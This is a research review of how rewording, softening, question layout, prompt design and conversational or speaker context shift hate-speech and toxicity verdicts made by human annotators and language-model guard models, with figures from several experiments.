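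A change in severity can also matter when the verdict stays the same. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) argues that the way a case is described can affect how strong people's moral intuitions about it are, replying to philosophers who had argued that those intuitions are fairly stable across descriptions. If a platform uses severity to decide which reports moderators see first or which users lose their accounts, softened wording could change those decisions even if moderators still deleted the same comments.

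### Slurs that the softening removed

Park and colleagues interviewed half of each group and showed them the original wording of the comments they had moderated. Some participants from the hidden-target and softened-wording groups then wanted to delete comments they had kept. These comments often contained slurs, for example for feminists, Chinese people or Japanese people, that the tool had covered or replaced with neutral names.

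The researchers also asked whether switching to another softened version had ever changed a moderator's decision, but they do not report how many said yes. That figure would have been useful because the three versions of a comment were about equally mild, so changing a decision between them would have been closer to inconsistency than changing it after seeing a slur.

Some participants who could reveal the original comments did so much more often than others. Half of those interviewed said they did so often because they couldn't decide from the softened text alone, while another participant did so only twice. This group's results therefore mix judgments of softened comments with judgments of original ones. The group also deleted the most hateful comments, and Park and colleagues think this may be because its members could check for slurs.

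The scoring makes the results for slurs harder to interpret. The researchers compared every decision with the label for the original comment, even when the participant had read a milder version. They therefore counted it as an error when a participant kept a comment because the softened version was acceptable. Some of the apparent errors in the altered-text groups may be correct judgments of the text those participants saw.

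The participants also differed from professional moderators. Most were in their twenties, 11 of the 80 had moderated an online community, and they worked from a definition of hate speech instead of a platform's detailed rules. They spent less than an hour on the task, and their decisions didn't remove anyone's posts. More detailed rules might make people less sensitive to wording, or more sensitive if the rules list forbidden words.

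### When a new wording should change the verdict

Two sentences can make the same claim and still deserve different verdicts. Consider two posts on a forum for the residents of a building:

- "The students upstairs are noisy every night."
- "The damn students upstairs are noisy every night."

Both posts are true in the same circumstances. If the forum bans only false accusations, a moderator should treat them alike. If it bans rudeness towards neighbours, the moderator can reasonably remove the post with "damn" and leave the other. A third version, "Every night, the students upstairs make a lot of noise", differs from the first in word order and phrasing but not in attitude, so a moderator has no reason under either rule to treat those two differently.

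So whether a moderator is right to change a verdict depends on whether the rewording changed something relevant to the rule. Rehren makes a similar distinction for moral judgments in general. It is fine to judge two promises differently if keeping one would cause great harm, but if someone judges the same promise differently on two days without learning anything new, at least one of the judgments is wrong.

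Hate speech rules usually cover more than a comment's literal claim. A slur expresses contempt for a whole group even when the sentence's claim is harmless. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that the noun itself could be the hate speech, and another thought the choice of words could decide whether a comment should stay up "even if the content is the same". If a rule prohibits such contempt, replacing a slur with the group's ordinary name removes part of the violation, so a moderator who deletes the original and keeps the reworded comment is applying the rule correctly.

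Other participants thought the main harm remained after softening because the sentence still demeaned a group. Some people who read softened wording said they had judged comments more by overall content than by particular words. Without a detailed rule, either approach is defensible, and moderators who take different approaches could disagree even if each were perfectly consistent.

Hiding the target removes information that often decides the verdict. One participant said the comment about Korea's downfall would not be hate speech if it blamed criminals instead of women. Someone who keeps that comment while the target is hidden, then deletes it after seeing the word "women", has good reason to change their decision.

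Changes in directness are harder to judge. "Somebody should have a word with those students" may be a mild complaint or a hint that the students deserve to be threatened. The hint does much the same harm as an open threat if most readers understand it, and less if few do. Until a platform decides whether its rule is about what the writer meant or what readers are likely to understand, nobody can say whether a moderator who treats the hint and the open threat differently is being inconsistent.

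Softening a comment can also unintentionally change its claim. An embarrassing moment is much less serious than a downfall, so the softened comment accuses women of less. An automatic similarity score does not reliably catch this, because two sentences on the same subject can score as similar even if one makes a much stronger claim. Park and colleagues also checked the paraphrases by hand, but they were looking for gentler wording that preserved the meaning, and those aims often conflict.

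When a rewording changes nothing that matters under the rule, both versions deserve the same verdict, so a moderator or guard model that deletes one and keeps the other is wrong about one of them. If it does this on 20% of such pairs, it is wrong about at least 10% of the individual texts, whatever the correct verdicts are. The true error rate may be much higher, because it can also be wrong about both texts in a pair.

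Counting every changed verdict as an error doesn't work for pairs of comments that differ in tone. A judge who reacts correctly to slurs will change many verdicts when a researcher removes them, and would therefore score worse than a judge who ignores slurs and changes none.

Labels need even more care when annotators report what they themselves find hateful, because no written rule defines which differences in wording count. A researcher would have to ask them whether they were reacting to the wording, or show them each version more than once to see whether they consistently preferred one.

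### What comparing groups cannot show

In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants deleted 62% of the hateful comments in their original form and 67% in the softened form. Different people read the original and softened versions, so these averages don't determine how often one person's verdict depends on the wording. If each participant had judged both versions, with the same averages, anywhere from 5% to 71% of verdicts could have differed. The figure would be 5% if softening only changed verdicts from "keep" to "delete", and 71% if it changed 38% of all verdicts from "keep" to "delete" and 33% from "delete" to "keep".

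Wording can also change people's moral judgments. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people judge the same situation differently depending on how it is described, for instance by lives saved or lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of many experiments on descriptions that stress good or bad outcomes. In experiments that compared groups, the average effect was half a standard deviation, which fell to 0.22 standard deviations after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

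An effect of 0.22 is fairly small. If one description split people evenly between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the other would split them roughly 59% to 41%. At least 9% of people would answer differently under the two descriptions, and as many as 91% could if most of the changes cancelled out.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments on separate groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects. According to them, all earlier experiments on moral framing had used such groups. They instead had the same people judge differently framed versions, for four types of framing effect. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A person may be easily swayed by wording on one question but not on another.

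When the same people judge both versions, some of their judgments will change regardless of the wording. In Rehren's later retest of moral dilemmas, 14% of judgments switched from one verdict to the other. The researchers had changed only the characters' names, to make the dilemmas harder to recognise, and had matched the new names to the old ones for gender, ethnicity and length. The rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, to 20% for one about where to direct poisonous gas. A framing experiment on the same dilemmas would have to find more changes than this retest did before wording could explain any of them.

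### Judging two versions side by side

People may also give matching answers because they notice that two cases are alike. *Moral framing effects within subjects* does not determine how much this affects content moderation, but *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tests it for moral judgments. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time.

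The 62% figure counts any pair of ratings that differed by at least one point as inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how often verdicts changed. The average gap across all pairs was about one point. In Rehren's retest, about half of the ratings changed by at least a point even though the framing stayed the same, so a good part of the 62% could be noise.

The participants then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, another saw each pair together on one screen, and another saw each pair together along with their own earlier answers and a question about whether those answers were consistent. Adding up the gaps over all five pairs gives an inconsistency score from 0 to 25:

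| Second round | Score before | Score after | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| One screen, with a question about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

Showing the cases together reduced inconsistency significantly more than repeating them separately. Asking people about their consistency added no clear benefit beyond that (p = 0.069). Many inconsistencies remained in every group, including some that participants had acknowledged.

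A side-by-side test would therefore make moderators look more consistent than they are when they see comments one at a time. It is still useful for measuring whether a person thinks, on reflection, that two wordings deserve the same verdict. A platform could use it to find out which rewordings its moderators consider equivalent, then put the two versions in the ordinary queue weeks apart to see whether the moderators judge them the same way.

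None of these experiments had the same people judge neutral paraphrases of one message for harm. Park and colleagues came closest with their normal comments, which the language model reworded without softening. Participants deleted about 4% of the originals and about 7% of the reworded versions. But different people read the two versions, rounding in the published figures could account for most of the gap, and participants who expected softened language may have grown suspicious of harmless comments.

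A direct test would have each person judge the same comments twice, a few weeks apart. The second time, some comments would be unchanged, some neutrally paraphrased and some softened. If people changed their judgments more often on the neutral paraphrases than on the unchanged comments, the difference would show the effect of wording that ought not to matter. A shift towards "keep" on the softened comments would show sensitivity to tone.

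If people contradict themselves on 25% of unchanged comments and 30% of neutral paraphrases, the test would need about 1,250 repeated judgments of each kind to detect the difference reliably. In practice it would need more, because one person's judgments are not independent of one another. The bilingual retest had about 1,050 in each half.

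## The same 3,000 tweets under different question layouts, judged by people and by language models

Besides translating or softening a comment, a researcher can leave the text alone and change how the question appears on the screen. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, showed the same 3,000 tweets to 917 people under five question layouts. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, later gave those tweets to seven language models under twelve layouts. Both experiments asked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between people and models.

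### Five layouts and five groups of people

Kern and colleagues took the tweets from an existing collection and deliberately included many contested ones. The three people who originally labelled each tweet had disagreed on 64% of the sample.

The new annotators, all in the United States, first read a tutorial. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to humiliate or insult its members, and offensive language as language that some people find highly offensive but that falls short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one layout and gave them up to 50 tweets. The layouts were:

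- One screen: the annotator saw the tweet once and ticked "hate speech", "offensive language" or both, or indicated that neither applied.
- Two screens, hate first: the annotator decided whether the tweet contained hate speech, then saw it again on the next screen and decided whether it contained offensive language.
- Two screens, offence first: the annotator answered the same two questions in the opposite order.
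- Two rounds, hate first: the annotator judged all 50 tweets for hate speech, then went through the same 50 again for offensive language.
- Two rounds, offence first: the annotator did the offensive-language round before the hate-speech round.

Every tweet received three labels of each kind in every layout, with these results:

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
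| Two screens, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two rounds, hate first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two rounds, offence first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People found the least hate and the least offence when both options were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that most researchers use this layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, which survey researchers call satisficing. That would explain the missing offensive labels better than the missing hate labels, because the hate speech box came first. Seeing both categories together may also have made people think too hard about the difference between them. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

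Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report that the two-screen layouts differed significantly in hate labels, but the gap is only 1.4 percentage points, and each layout had about 180 annotators. If the share of tweets each annotator labelled as hate had a standard deviation of 10 points, two groups of that size would typically differ by about a point even under identical layouts. The full ranges across layouts, 6.7 points for hate and 7.4 for offence, are much harder to attribute to chance.

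The researchers also compared layouts tweet by tweet, using the majority label from each layout's three annotators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and read on the same scale. Alpha between pairs of layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. If majority labels marked tweets as offensive or hateful about as often as individual annotators did, two layouts disagreed on roughly 13% to 18% of tweets for offensive language and 17% to 22% for hate speech.

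Much of this disagreement is unrelated to layout, because each layout had different annotators, and a majority of three is noisy even when the same people vote twice. Kern and colleagues did not have a second group annotate the tweets under the same layout, so they could not measure how much disagreement to expect without a layout change. The closest substitute is the pair of two-screen layouts, which differ only in question order. The alpha between them for hate speech was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 between the one-screen layout and the two-screen layout that started with hate speech. So for hate speech, most of the disagreement probably comes from the annotators rather than the layouts.

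For offensive language, labels from the one-screen layout agreed less with those from the other four layouts (alpha of 0.63 to 0.66) than labels from those four agreed with one another (0.70 to 0.74).

### What a layout passes on to a trained model

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for such tasks. This is another way to separate the effect of layout from noise, because random differences between annotators tend to cancel out when a model learns from thousands of labels, while a shift shared by everyone who used a layout does not.

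On tweets they had not seen, the classifiers agreed with one another about hate speech at an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, far above the 0.48 to 0.60 for the human majorities, and no layout stood out. For offensive language, the classifier trained on one-screen labels agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. It had apparently learned a different line between offensive and inoffensive from its training labels.

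The one-screen classifier also did worst at predicting offensive labels collected under all five layouts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77%, against 79% to 80% for the others. But classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, so using a different layout made little practical difference here.

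### Questions that people can skip

The order of questions matters more when one answer saves work. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, asked 1,007 people to sort 20 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some chose a category on one screen. Others answered a yes-or-no question and saw a second question only after one of the answers. Kern and colleagues give the results:

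| How people answered | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate question first, offence question only after "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offence question first, hate question only after "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

(The last column is the remainder after the other two.) In both two-step versions, people gave more of the answer that ended the task. They labeled more tweets as hate speech when "yes, this is hate speech" let them move on, and more as neither hateful nor offensive when "no, this isn't offensive" did. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) discusses this kind of shortcut as "motivated misreporting", survey researchers' term for wrong answers that people give to reduce their workload.

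Kern and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their annotators had to answer both questions whatever their first answer was, and when the questions were on separate screens, swapping their order changed the share of offensive labels by only 0.3 percentage points and the share of hate labels by 1.4. The experiments also differed in other ways, but a platform that asks moderators to fill in a longer form when they remove a post should expect fewer removals.

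### Worse tweets beforehand, and more tweets beforehand

The order of the tweets may have a larger effect. In the 2022 experiment, people who labelled a set of moderately hateful tweets after milder ones called 51% of them hate speech, compared with 33% for people who labelled the same tweets after more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because people judge an item by how it differs from what they have just seen. Eckman and colleagues present this as "some evidence" and Beck calls it initial evidence, so the exact size of the gap may not replicate.

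A contrast effect close to 18 points would matter in moderation. After a run of violent threats, a moderator might leave up an insult they would otherwise have removed. In the threshold model, the threats have raised the moderator's threshold for removal. Repeating the test with the same tweets in the same order would not reveal the problem, because the surrounding tweets would shift the judgments in the same direction both times.

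Beck therefore recommends showing items in random order. This conflicts with active learning, a common way to save money on labelling, in which a partly trained model selects the items whose labels would improve it most. Those items may resemble one another, and the annotator then judges each against a biased set of surrounding items.

In a 2024 experiment that Beck summarises, annotators also became less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. The effect was statistically significant but small. It could be due to fatigue, or the annotators may have become used to the material.

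The two-round layouts show a similar pattern. People labeled tweets offensive 4.6 points less often when that question came in the second round, and hateful 1.7 points less often when the hate question did. Kern and colleagues suspect that annotators got tired and did worse in the second half, but they didn't test this directly. The annotators had also already seen each tweet once, so it may have affected them less the second time.

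### Seven models and twelve designs

Reiter and colleagues asked language models for the same two judgments, with the same definitions, and varied the prompts in three ways. They asked about offence and hate in one prompt, starting with either, or in separate prompts. They included either one tweet per prompt or a fixed, random batch of six. In some designs, they also asked the model to state its confidence in each label from 0% to 100%. Combining these options gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs.

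The seven models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, and two models from Mistral. Each model labelled every tweet three times under every design, with sampling randomness left on. This produced about 756,000 labels for each kind of content.

When nothing changed between runs, the models' labels were very repeatable, with a median kappa of 0.91. To compare designs, the researchers used each model's most common label for each tweet over the three runs, which removes most of the random variation. The median kappa between two designs was 0.76. If a model labeled 30% of tweets hateful, that would mean about one tweet in ten got a different label when the design changed. The models' agreement with the majority of the human annotators was lower, at 0.54.

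A researcher who only reran one prompt would therefore conclude that the labeller was reliable and miss most of the instability. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Some of that range comes from the choice of model. Averaged over designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

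Reiter and colleagues express this as a margin of error. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives the estimated share of offensive tweets a margin of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs widens the margin only to 1.6 points, but adding the variation between designs as well widens it to 11.1, and adding the choice of model widens it to 12.8. For hate speech, the margin with all these sources included is 17.7 points. An estimate from one model and one design, chosen without testing others, is therefore about as precise as an estimate from a random sample of 39 tweets for offence, or 27 for hate, if the labelling never varied.

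### Comparing people and models on like terms

Nobody asked the human annotators for confidence scores, so the fair comparison uses only the six model designs that didn't ask for them either. Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful under each design, then took the standard deviation across designs. For offensive language, it was 4.63 percentage points for the models and 3.31 for people. For hate speech, it was 5.13 for the models and 2.70 for people. The models' standard deviation was therefore 1.4 times that of people for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech.

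The models differed a great deal, however. The last two columns of this table are rough estimates of how much each model's prevalence varied, calculated from the average effects that Reiter and colleagues report for question structure and batching:

| Judge | Mean kappa, repeated runs | Mean kappa, different designs | Variation in offence (points) | Variation in hate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
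| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| People, in groups of about 180 | – | – | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Combined over the seven models, these estimates give 5.0 points for offence and 4.7 for hate, close to the published 4.63 and 5.13. Without Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that could barely repeat its own labels, the offence figure falls to about 2.9, below the human figure, while the hate figure falls to about 4.1, still above the human figure for that question. GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 varied less than people on both questions. So the finding that models are more sensitive to design than people holds for only some models.

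The layouts tested on people and on models also differed. Batching several tweets together had the largest average effect on the models' offensive labels, lowering their share by 5.9 points. People might have been just as sensitive to batching, but no human layout put several tweets on one screen.

The comparison is also uneven because each human figure averages the judgments of about 180 people, while each model is a single judge. If one person finds more hate under a new layout and another finds less, their changes cancel in the group's total. Averaging the models has the same effect, because batching raised hate labels in three of them and lowered them in four. The seven-model average varies between designs by about 3.5 points for offence and 1.7 for hate, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people.

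No annotator worked under more than one layout, so the data don't show how far a single person's prevalence moves between layouts. Comparing one model with a crowd is still useful in practice, because a platform that installs one guard model gets that model's response to its prompt rather than the average it would get from hiring a crowd.

Asking about hate and offence together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the prompt asked about offence first. The human screen listed hate first. With that order, the models' share rose by only 1.1 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell by 2.2.

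The models also had to give an explicit verdict on each question, while a person could tick one box and leave the other blank. If people labeled fewer tweets offensive because they were satisficing, the prompt kept the models from taking the same shortcut. Reiter and colleagues conclude that tests on people can't predict how a particular model will respond to a design, which seems right whatever the cause.

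### Why steadier labels can give a less steady total

The models look more consistent than people on individual tweets. Their median kappa between designs was 0.76, while people's alphas between layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. But the total number of tweets labeled hateful varied more for the models than for people.

Verdict changes in opposite directions cancel, so the share of tweets judged to be hate speech shifts only by the difference between them. For people, the majority verdict differed between two layouts on roughly 20% of tweets, but the share judged to be hate speech differed by only about 3 percentage points on average. That requires something like 12% of tweets changing in one direction and 8% in the other. For a typical model, the verdict differed between two layouts on about 10% of tweets and the share differed by perhaps 6 points, so about 8% changed in one direction and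 2% in the other.

In the threshold model, this is the difference between noise and a shifted threshold. People also have different thresholds, and the average threshold of a random group stays much the same under any layout unless the layout affects most people in the same way. A language model with little noise has a single threshold, so when a new prompt shifts it, the judgments of nearly all the borderline tweets change in the same direction.

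The tweet-by-tweet figures also overstate how consistent the models are relative to people, because they compare a model with itself but people with other people. Comparing two different models would be closer to comparing two groups of annotators, and two models could differ by 21 points in prevalence.

A steady total can hide wrong labels in the same way. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), three small models labelled 500 tweets, 43.0% of which were hate speech according to the dataset. One model, Zephyr, also labelled exactly 43.0% as hate speech, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two kinds of error cancelled out. A shift in the threshold for hate speech matters most to researchers measuring how common it is, while individual errors matter more to someone whose own post is under review.

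### What a model's stated confidence can reveal

One possible safeguard is to ask the model how sure it is and send the doubtful cases to a person. Reiter and colleagues conclude that this can't replace comparing designs, because a model's confidence tracks its own repeated outputs more closely than it tracks human labels. Their detailed figures support using confidence scores more than that conclusion suggests.

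The study compared the models' stated confidence with how often their labels matched other labels for the same tweets. If labels given with 90% confidence match 90% of the time, the gap is zero. For hate speech, the average gap was smallest, at 5.9 percentage points, when the comparison was with the same model under another design. It was 9.6 points for another run of the same design and 16.3 for an individual human annotator. Stated confidence was too low as a prediction of how often a model would repeat its own label and too high as a prediction of how often a person would agree with it.

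Low confidence also helped identify labels that changed between designs. For each model, the researchers calculated how often a tweet whose label changed had lower confidence than a tweet whose label did not, where 50% would be no better than chance. The figure was 93% for GPT-5.4 on both questions, 71% for GPT-4o-mini's offensive labels, and 68% for Llama 3.1 8B's hate labels.

A low confidence score suggests that a tweet is close to the threshold, so its label would change if a new design shifted the threshold. But the score doesn't predict which designs would do that, in which direction, or by how much. A researcher could identify every fragile tweet in a collection and still not know whether another reasonable prompt would count 20% of the tweets as hateful or 35%.

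All seven models stated lower confidence when the same tweets came in batches of six, and for offensive language, average confidence fell by 6.6 points. A rule that sends everything below 85% confidence to a moderator would then send more tweets, even though the tweets were the same. Asking the models for their confidence also raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points and lowered the share of hate labels by 1.0 point.

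### Rewording the instructions

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of the definitions and basic instructions constant, so their experiment does not measure the effect of rephrasing them. Other researchers have tested rephrasing, though mostly on smaller models or easier material.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 600 randomly chosen online comments. The models labelled the comments under four published definitions of hate speech and two paraphrases of one of those definitions. They could answer that a comment fitted the definition, that it did not, or that the text gave too little information. Paraphrasing the definition without changing the rule changed 1.4% to 2.2% of labels, depending on the model, while switching to a different definition changed 2.9% to 5.0%.

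The larger effect of a new definition is a good sign, because a model that follows its instructions should change some labels when the rule changes. The small effect of paraphrasing is less reassuring than it looks, because no model labelled more than 3.3% of the comments as hate speech under any definition, so there were few such labels for a paraphrase to remove. If two wordings each flagged 2.5% of comments and disagreed on 1.6% of them, their kappa would be about 0.67, which is lower than the typical kappa for two of Reiter and colleagues' designs.

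Mamaev and colleagues found larger effects on other subjects. Paraphrasing a definition of terrorism changed 11% to 14% of labels on news reports that included many borderline cases. Some such changes can be random. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 on some reports about assassinations with an unchanged prompt, 12.2% of its labels changed, about as many as when they paraphrased the definition (12.1%). The rerun covered few texts, but it shows that tests of models with random output, like tests of people, need a control that repeats the judgment with nothing reworded.

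Claude Sonnet 5's labels also depended strongly on one another when it labeled texts in batches. It received up to 50 texts at a time, and on one set of political claims it gave every text in a batch the same label. With one prompt, it labeled every text in four of the twelve batches "too little information" and every text in the other eight "does not fit". When the researchers reran one of those four batches, all 50 labels changed. Counting such labels as 50 independent judgments would badly understate the uncertainty.

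Weaker models' verdicts can change much more when a policy is reworded. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports how often models flagged harmless items under an original moderation prompt, a paraphrase of it, and a version that swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag". On XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of harmless items with the original prompt, 49% with the paraphrase and 33% with the letters swapped. The paraphrase alone must therefore have changed the verdict on at least 48% of the harmless items.

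The paraphrase changed the error rates of two other small models by at most 4 points. Swapping the letters affected them more. On a benchmark of ethical judgments, Gemma 2 9B went from missing 6% of the items it should have flagged to missing 46%. The swap exchanged the meanings of the two letters but left the policy unchanged, so no reading of the policy justifies the difference.

Kotte added text to the instructions, such as a reminder about safety and fairness or a request to reason before answering. These additions lowered the share of tweets that Mistral's 7B model called hate speech from 75.2% to between 65.0% and 70.0%. Even the lowest share was far above the dataset's 43.0%, so the choice of prompt mattered less than the model's tendency to flag too much.

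More recent models look stable on everyday posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models judged randomly chosen posts under increasingly detailed policies, and they gave 95% and 96% of posts the same verdict under every policy. Some of the remaining changes may be correct, because the longer policies contained more information. But most random posts clearly break or clearly follow the policy, while Reiter and colleagues' tweets were chosen to include many that people had disagreed about. On those tweets, even GPT-5.4 changed about 14% of its labels at least once across the question layouts.

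*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that nearly identical versions of a moderation policy produced similar overall accuracy but different verdicts on the same items. In a much larger experiment, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) compared 16 prompt designs on four tasks, including labelling toxic comments. Accuracy depended on the prompt, and a change that helped one model could hurt another.

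One remedy is to run several prompts and take a majority vote. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. A majority vote over ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and cut the variation in agreement by about 90%, but took ten times as many model calls. This task did not involve judging harm, but voting should also help with harm judgments when different wordings push borderline items in different directions.

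Kern and colleagues likewise suggest mixing several layouts when people do the labelling. Averaging across prompts or layouts gives a steadier result, but the result still depends on which ones are included. If all ten prompts present tweets in batches of six, for example, a vote will not remove the effect of batching.

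## What raters are told about the speaker and the conversation

Moderators usually see some context with a comment, such as the message it answers, the article above it or something about its author. Several experiments have varied this context while keeping the comment and the question the same. Some of the resulting changes in verdict are reasonable, but others are not, such as when a comment looks mild only because the previous one in the queue was vicious.

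### The speaker's dialect, race and group

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" in two widely used datasets. A classifier trained on one of these datasets wrongly labeled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in the dialect.

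The researchers then had crowd workers label 1,351 tweets, with five people judging each tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. The researchers told a second group the tweet's likely dialect and encouraged a third to consider the author's likely race. No one worked in more than one condition. The answers for tweets in African American English were:

| What annotators knew | Could offend someone: yes | Maybe | No | Offends me: yes |
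|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Either kind of information must have changed at least 12% of the answers about whether a tweet could offend someone, and more if some changes cancelled out. Only the information about race made a significant difference to whether people said a tweet offended them personally.

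Dialect is relevant because it affects what the words mean. Race can be relevant too, since the same word may be friendly from one speaker and an insult from another. But Sap and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about race may also make annotators careful not to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of their annotators were white. The "maybe" answers are slight evidence of this, because they became more common when annotators thought about race and less common when they learned which dialect the speaker used.

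*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in automated moderation, cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem comes from annotation rather than the tweets. That seems right, since the tweets were the same in every condition. The review also describes a 2022 study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling annotators about dialect may not help much when they hold such beliefs.

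The speaker's identity matters most for slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators called 15.5% of posts containing such slurs harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group, and 82.4% harmful when they assumed the author was an outsider. The two figures cover slightly different sets of posts (752 and 641), but the verdict on most posts clearly depended on the author's identity, which was not in the text.

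A platform often doesn't know that fact. Sap and colleagues inferred dialect from a tweet's vocabulary, which is an uncertain guide to who wrote it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), another study of reclaimed language, did not guess group membership from location, profile or dialect, because a wrong guess could lead to wrong conclusions about how someone was using a slur. It instead asked annotators to suppose each kind of author. A moderator has good reason to change a verdict based on who the author is, but the new verdict would be wrong if the moderator had guessed wrong about the author.

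### The comment being answered

The reply "Great argument!" is harmless by itself, but it can be sarcastic under a comment that calls somebody stupid. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often seeing the conversation changes raters' judgments. One group of crowd workers rated 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, seeing each comment alone. Another group also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The two groups' combined labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it.

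Thirteen changes is a lot because few comments were toxic to begin with. The first group called 11 comments toxic and the second called 16, but only seven comments were on both lists. The kappa between the two groups' labels is about 0.49, no higher than one person's agreement with their own earlier labels in the bilingual retest. Some of the 13 changes are probably noise, but we can't tell how many because no third group relabelled the comments without context.

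The direction is also uncertain. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur 27% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence that context made annotators more likely to call Wikipedia comments toxic. Annotators who saw the previous comment called 151 of 10,000 comments toxic, while those who did not called 59 of another 10,000 toxic. However, the researchers had found in the first experiment that workers tended to ignore long contexts, so they also asked the group with context whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the one being rated. That question may explain the difference if it made people look harder for toxicity.

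On news sites, context had the opposite effect. For *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 10,000 comments that raters had already judged without context and had new raters on another platform judge each one with the previous comment shown. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. Many of these shifts were small, and the yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. The two groups had different raters and were different sizes, so some small shifts would have appeared even without added context.

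The largest drop in abusive labels when raters saw context was on Twitter. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, collected 8,018 tweets that had at least one earlier tweet in their thread. Crowd workers labelled the tweets with the thread visible, and about three months later workers from the same pool labelled them without it. The workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the thread and 800 (10%) abusive with it. At least 8.4% of the labels therefore changed, but the totals don't show how many changes in opposite directions cancelled out, or how often the same person judged both versions of a tweet.

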